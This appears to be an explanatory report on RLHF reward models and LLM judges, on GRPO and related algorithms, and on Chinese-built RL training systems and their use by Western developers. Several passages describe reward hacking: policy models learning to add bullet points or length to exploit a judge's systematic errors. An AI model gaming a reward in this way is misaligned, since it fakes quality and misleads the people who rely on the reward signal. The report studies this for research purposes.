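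The judge behind the collapse reached the right verdict for a bad reason more often than the other judge. On one benchmark, 59.0% of its correct verdicts had reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for the other judge. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy model trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

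Lai and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model as a judge in two ways. One version earned a reward for every correct verdict, and the other only when its reasons also matched the reference:

| Judge | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) | Average score of the policy model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.7 | 58.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 89.2 | 57.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8 | 59.7 |

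Training on verdicts alone made the judge 6.5 points more accurate and the policy model slightly worse. Across the judges tested, accuracy correlated with the policy model's performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. Counting only correct verdicts whose reasons matched the reference explanations raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. These correlations come from about seven judges, so the collapsed run could affect them greatly. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them.

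In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, Fudan and Tsinghua, broke annotators' written explanations into separate points. They rewarded a judge for finding those points as well as for reaching the right verdict. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of human reasons the judge found from 25% to 21%, while the new reward raised it to 37%. The policy model trained with the new judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On other hard prompts, the two models scored 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, a difference within the margin of error. The new judge was also more accurate, so better reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

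This judge reached 87.1% on RM-Bench, where the best model of 2024 averaged 70.1%. Between the two models, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 95.5% on mathematics and from 54.5% to 84.4% on code, but only from 69.5% to 74.9% on chat, where RLHF most needs a learned reward. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tries to capture how preferences differ between people, and reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

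### Why accuracy can mislead

One possible reason is that benchmark answers differ from those the policy model writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this difference can make accuracy on fixed answers misleading. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a small simulation in which the reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward eventually fell. Retraining the reward model during the run restored its accuracy on answers similar to those the current policy wrote.

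Wen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by taking the benchmark answers from the model that PPO started from. The correlation rose only slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-n. But PPO changes how a model writes, so answers from the starting model can't be used to find errors that appear later in training.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and the KL weight is 0.1. If their scores differ by 0.1, the ideal policy is 2.7 times as likely to produce the better answer as the worse one. If they differ by 0.5, it is 148 times as likely, but accuracy is the same in both cases. Fu and colleagues' bounded reward is the clearest evidence that this matters, because it kept PPO from collapsing without changing how the reward model ranked the answers to a prompt. The spread of scores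 should matter less under GRPO, which divides by it.

A third explanation is that training searches for the reward model's mistakes. Wen and colleagues worked out what would happen if a score were the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_z$. In that case

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_z},\qquad \text{real share of a gain}=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

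When the noise in a reward model's scores varies as much as the quality of the answers, the model's accuracy is 75% and half of any rise in the score reflects better answers. Such noise wastes effort but never makes the answers worse on average, and the amount wasted depends only on the reward model's accuracy.

The trained reward models did not fit this pattern. With some gold models, the true score hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling, while with others it clearly declined, even when the reward models were similarly accurate. Systematic errors could explain the decline, because a policy model can exploit a preference for long answers on every prompt but can't learn to repeat a random mistake. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some ranking errors are harmless or even help training. Weighting errors by the harm they do usually made accuracy a better predictor of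 the trained model's performance, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could start with a trusted gold model and build several reward models that agree with it on, say, 80% of ordinary pairs:

| Reward model | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Makes random errors on all answers | The effect of noise alone |
| Consistently overrates long answers | Whether training exploits patterned errors |
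| Makes more random errors on answers unlike the starting model's | Whether unfamiliar answers cause the gap |
| Ranks answers like the first but spreads the scores further apart | Whether the size of score differences matters |

Researchers would train the same policy model with each reward model, using PPO and the same KL weight, and save checkpoints at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, they would score new answers with the gold model to measure how often the reward model still ranked them correctly. People would judge a sample, since the gold model has its own biases.

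Developers could use the results to decide what to fix. If unfamiliar answers caused most of the problem, they should retrain the reward model during PPO. If the spread of scores mattered most, rescaling the reward would take less work than retraining. If the preference for length mattered most, they would have to remove it from the preference data or the reward model. A benchmark like RM-Bench, which varies style separately from content, would then be a better guide than average accuracy.

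## What was new compared with Western practice

Fudan, DeepSeek, ByteDance and the other Chinese groups started from methods that OpenAI and Anthropic had published, which makes it hard to say how much they added. One view is that they mostly disclosed and refined what was already known, by publishing their settings and running comparisons that Western companies had not published. Another is that they changed how developers do RLHF. Both can be true because they depend on different evidence. Assessing the first requires comparing the Chinese work with earlier publications, while the best evidence on the second is what developers outside China write about training their own models.

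### The nearest precedents

PPO-max is the method that draws most clearly on earlier Western work. InstructGPT already used the KL penalty and the pre-training text, and Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, also credit OpenAI with starting the value model from the reward model's weights. In 2020, two research groups, led by Engstrom and by Andrychowicz, had tested which of PPO's many small adjustments mattered, but only on simulated robots. The Fudan team did this for a language model and described what a collapsing training run looks like.

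PPO-max's influence is hard to trace for the same reason. The year after PPO-max was published, Hu and colleagues published a list of ways to keep PPO stable. The list includes several parts of PPO-max, such as normalising the rewards and freezing the policy model while the value model learns. They may have taken these from Fudan or from the earlier work Fudan drew on.

RAFT's loop of selecting good answers and training on them is older than RLHF for chat assistants. Ahmadian and colleagues point to 2018 work that used rewards to guide supervised training on language tasks. Expert iteration, which researchers in London introduced in 2017 for the board game Hex, has a similar loop. A program searches for good moves, learns to imitate them, and then searches again with the improved player. Dong and colleagues brought the idea to chat models, using a reward model trained on human preferences.

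InternLM2's conditional rewards were an explicit alternative to Llama 2's two reward models. The new part was the written instruction that lets one model do both jobs.

DeepSeek-GRM extended a line of research that was already active outside China. In 2024, *Generative Verifiers*, from Google DeepMind and its partners, and *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* both described reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and both improved results by combining several attempts. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had also used written principles. DeepSeek-GRM went further by learning to write its own principles.

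| Contribution | Nearest earlier Western work | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-max (2023) | InstructGPT; 2020 studies of PPO on simulated robots | Tests the adjustments on a language model; describes signs of collapse |
| RAFT (2023) | Best-of-n; expert iteration | Repeats the selection with a learned preference reward |
| Conditional rewards (2024) | Llama 2's two reward models | One reward model, with an instruction for each kind of preference |
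| GRPO (2024) | REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO, 2019) | Adds PPO's ratio and clipping, and divides by the group's standard deviation |
| DeepSeek-GRM (2025) | Critique-writing reward models; Constitutional AI | Writes principles for each query; learns them through reinforcement learning |

The first view is mostly right if we consider only precedent. Each of these methods has an identifiable forerunner, and most of the differences are modest.

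### Whether GRPO is special

GRPO is the hardest of these to judge because it is so widely used and so similar to RLOO, which Ahmadian and colleagues credit to a 2019 publication by Kool and colleagues. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists four differences between the two. GRPO uses a probability ratio, clipping and division by the group's standard deviation, which RLOO does not. GRPO also compares each answer with the average of the whole group, while RLOO leaves that answer out of the average.

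Leaving the answer out turns out to matter very little. For $G$ answers with an average reward of $\bar r$,

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

If four answers have rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 1.0, and the first answer is 1.0 above it. RLOO instead compares the first answer with the average of the other three, 0.67, which gives it an advantage of 1.33. Every answer's advantage is multiplied by the same 4/3, so a slightly lower learning rate would cancel the effect.

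GRPO takes the ratio and the clipping from PPO. Its main addition to the two methods it builds on is dividing by the standard deviation, which researchers in Singapore criticised and removed in Dr. GRPO.

Nathan Lambert, whose book on RLHF covers these algorithms, writes in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* that "GRPO is not a special RL algorithm." He argues that the algorithms in common use look so alike once implemented that decisions about batching and infrastructure often matter more than the details of the formula. He also notes that Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 used a different algorithm and that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an early reproduction of R1-Zero, got strong results with PPO. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that if a new method doesn't beat its baseline by something like a factor of two, its gain probably comes from tuning.

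Lambert calls GRPO a "brilliant little change". Standard practice in RLHF had been to train on one answer per prompt in each batch. GRPO made it normal to train reasoning models by comparing many answers to the same prompt.

GRPO could be important simply because it is cheap and simple, even if the algorithm is not otherwise special. Ahmadian and colleagues object to PPO's memory requirements and the niche expertise needed to tune it. GRPO has no value model, so more laboratories can afford to try reinforcement learning, and a failed run costs them less.

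Saving memory is a good reason to drop the value model, but not to prefer GRPO to RLOO or ReMax, which save the same memory. Some of the credit for dropping it belongs to Li and colleagues in Shenzhen, who argued against value models for RLHF in October 2023, four months before either Cohere's paper or DeepSeek's. Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere describe that work as concurrent with theirs. The mathematics came from older Western work, but a Chinese group was among the first to apply it to RLHF for language models.

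GRPO probably became the default less because of its formula than because it was the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a strong model that developers could download and test. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Its training also used no value model and took an average reward as the baseline, and Lambert considers its report more detailed than R1's. But Moonshot did not release the weights and the model was not quite as good, so it had much less impact.

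### Software for sharing or dividing the processors

If Lambert is right that infrastructure often matters more than the formula, the training software deserves at least as much attention as the algorithms. The Chinese contribution to this software was mainly practical.

PPO alternates between writing answers, scoring them and training, and each step uses hardware differently. Developers can let all the models take turns on the same processors, which keeps every processor busy but leaves little memory for each step. Or they can give each model its own processors, which frees memory but makes some processors sit idle, because training can't start until there are answers to learn from.

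OpenRLHF, whose developers included people at ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba, runs the models used in PPO on separate processors, whereas Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat runs them on the same ones. Separating the models frees memory, so OpenRLHF can generate more answers at once, which matters because generation takes up most of PPO's time. OpenRLHF also uses vLLM, a program built for fast text generation, to produce the answers.

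On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, OpenRLHF was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that Hu and colleagues had tuned and partly debugged themselves. For the 70-billion-parameter model, processing 1,024 prompts took 75 minutes instead of 173. For the smallest model, generation time fell from 590 seconds to 263, but training time rose from 126 seconds to 171, presumably because fewer processors were working on training.

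In *HybridFlow*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance examined when each arrangement is better. Their system, released as verl, supports any placement and uses a search program to pick one. PPO's four models can be grouped in 15 ways, not counting the choice of how many processors each group gets.

Having the models share processors was fastest on clusters of 16 to 64 processors, but with 128 processors and 13-billion-parameter models, full separation was fastest. In that setup, half the processors ran the policy model, a quarter ran the value model and an eighth ran each of the other two. A small cluster can keep all its processors busy on one job at a time, but on a large one, each processor's share of the batch gets so small that communication takes up too much of the time.

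HybridFlow also cut the time needed to switch between training the model and generating text with it, by 55% on average and by up to 89% for the largest model. The switch takes time because the two jobs need the model's weights divided differently among the processors, so the system has to rearrange them in every round. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this means rearranging 140 gigabytes.

Across the PPO tests, HybridFlow processed on average 3.7 times as many tokens per second as DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.3 times as many as OpenRLHF and 12.5 times as many as Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner. The comparison with NeMo-Aligner is weak evidence about the effect of model placement, because that system lacked the standard key-value cache for earlier tokens and so generated text very slowly. Sheng and colleagues also made every answer the same length, to be fair to systems that handle uneven batches badly. Real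 answers vary a lot in length, so these ratios may not hold in ordinary training.

For researchers, the more useful feature may be how HybridFlow organises the code. One central program directs the models, and each model runs its own distributed computation. A researcher can therefore remove the value model, as ReMax does, or add a cost model, as Safe RLHF does, with a few lines of code. Sheng and colleagues ran both methods this way. The design made it much easier to try the many variants of PPO that groups were proposing.

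Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), a Tsinghua team, took flexible placement further with *ReaL*, released as ReaLHF. Their system treats a round of PPO as six separate tasks and can move the weights to different processors for each one. On 64 processors this gives more than 10<sup>16</sup> possible plans, so the software estimates running times and searches for a good plan, usually in a few minutes. ReaL ran up to 3.6 times as fast as rival systems, which included OpenRLHF and verl. Compared with a sensible plan borrowed from pre-training, the searched plans were 54% faster on average, and 81% faster with long texts.

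Alibaba's ROLL lets the user choose between sharing and separating. According to *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), ROLL builds on HybridFlow's central program, and Alibaba used ROLL to train a model with more than 200 billion parameters on thousands of processors for about two weeks without interruption.

By then, reasoning models had made uneven answers the main problem. The longest answer in a batch can be more than 20 times the median length, and everything else waits for it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, describe ROLL Flash, which puts writing and training on separate processors and runs them at the same time. Suppose each round needs $N$ answers on $K$ processors, an answer takes $w$ seconds to write and $u$ to train on, on average, and the slowest takes $L$ seconds to write. If the software uses each answer once, a round takes at most

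$$\frac{N}{K}(w+u) + L \quad\text{in turns,} \qquad \frac{N}{K}(w+u) + \frac{L}{1+\alpha} \quad\text{in parallel}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of updates by which the writing model may lag behind, and the parallel version divides the processors in the best proportion. With four answers per processor, 30 seconds to write, 10 to train and a slowest answer of 600 seconds, the limit is 760 seconds in turns. It falls to 460 if the writer may be one update behind and 360 if it may be two behind. Most of the benefit comes from the first few updates of lag, and Lu and colleagues found the same in practice.

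With the same number of processors, ROLL Flash was up to 2.2 times as fast as alternating between generating answers and training on them for problems with checkable answers, and up to 2.7 times as fast for agent tasks. Its drawback is that the model learns from slightly outdated answers, but several existing corrections, including MiniMax's CISPO, kept the final results as good as before.

OpenRLHF, HybridFlow and ROLL also build on Western software. All three use Ray and vLLM, which began at Berkeley, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Their developers' achievement was to adapt these tools to the unusual schedule of RLHF and release the results for free.

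### Documented use outside China

An early case was Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that Hugging Face released in October 2023. Hugging Face trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset that researchers at Tsinghua and elsewhere had built by having GPT-4, rather than people, rate four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. The algorithm came from Stanford and the base model from the French company Mistral, so the Chinese contribution was the data.

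Mistral trained its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025), with GRPO, a Chinese algorithm, which it changed much as other developers had. It dropped the KL penalty because the model moved far from its starting point even with the penalty, and the reference model took up computation. It adopted the higher upper clipping limit and the gradual penalty for overlong answers from DAPO, and also filtered out groups of answers that were all right or all wrong. It rescaled the advantages over a larger batch instead of dividing them by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

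The American nonprofit Ai2 made similar choices in *Olmo 3* (2025), whose training method builds on GRPO with improvements from DAPO and Dr. GRPO, including weighting every token equally and not dividing by the standard deviation. Ai2 also tried ignoring answers that hit the length limit, which had helped in DAPO's own test. It found no consistent benefit, though Nvidia found that this helped on reasoning tests. Western developers were evidently testing these changes individually rather than adopting them all together.

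Nvidia's case is the most relevant to RLHF, because it used GRPO with rewards learned from preferences as well as with checked answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that Nvidia trained from Alibaba's Qwen3, also with GRPO. The judge reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 to 6. In training, its reward drops by one point for every point of difference between its scores or ranking and the labels. A near miss therefore brings only a small penalty, whereas DeepSeek-GRM's rule treated each judgment as simply right or wrong.

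DeepSeek-GRM had some influence on Nvidia, which cites it among several studies showing that judges of this kind generalise better than conventional reward models. But Nvidia built its method on its own earlier research.

With GRPO, such a judge would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair among 16 answers to a prompt, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. The answers also got longer during training. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the judge was not given, so Nvidia did not regard it as reward hacking. Nvidia added a bonus for answers shorter than others in the same group, and length fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

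Nvidia's version also illustrates Lambert's point. It updates the model only once on each batch of 2,048 answers, so PPO's clipping should have almost no effect. Without clipping, the method is very close to RLOO with a division by the standard deviation.

Later Nvidia models continued in this direction. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports using the same Qwen3-based judge for RLHF, this time comparing every pair. The main reinforcement learning stage in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) still largely follows GRPO, in an asynchronous form. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) reports training another Nvidia model with MiniMax's CISPO on tasks from the American company Surge AI. One run raised the model's score on a software engineering test from 86.9% to 92.1%. The study was designed to measure the value of the tasks, so it doesn't show that CISPO was better than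 the alternatives.

The software's influence on these companies is less direct. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano with its own NeMo RL, and Mistral wrote its own system, which it describes as similar to several earlier ones, including OpenRLHF and HybridFlow.

These reports support the second view for one large part of the field. Open developers in France and the United States now commonly train on groups of answers without a value model, using corrections that came largely from Chinese companies. However, most of that training uses checkable rewards. Nvidia's reports are good evidence that practice has changed in learning from human preferences, but they come from a single company.

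OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about how they train their current models for outsiders to tell whether they use any of these methods. In the months after R1's release, Lambert wrote that many leading laboratories were not using GRPO for their experiments. Apple's choice of RLOO is consistent with that.
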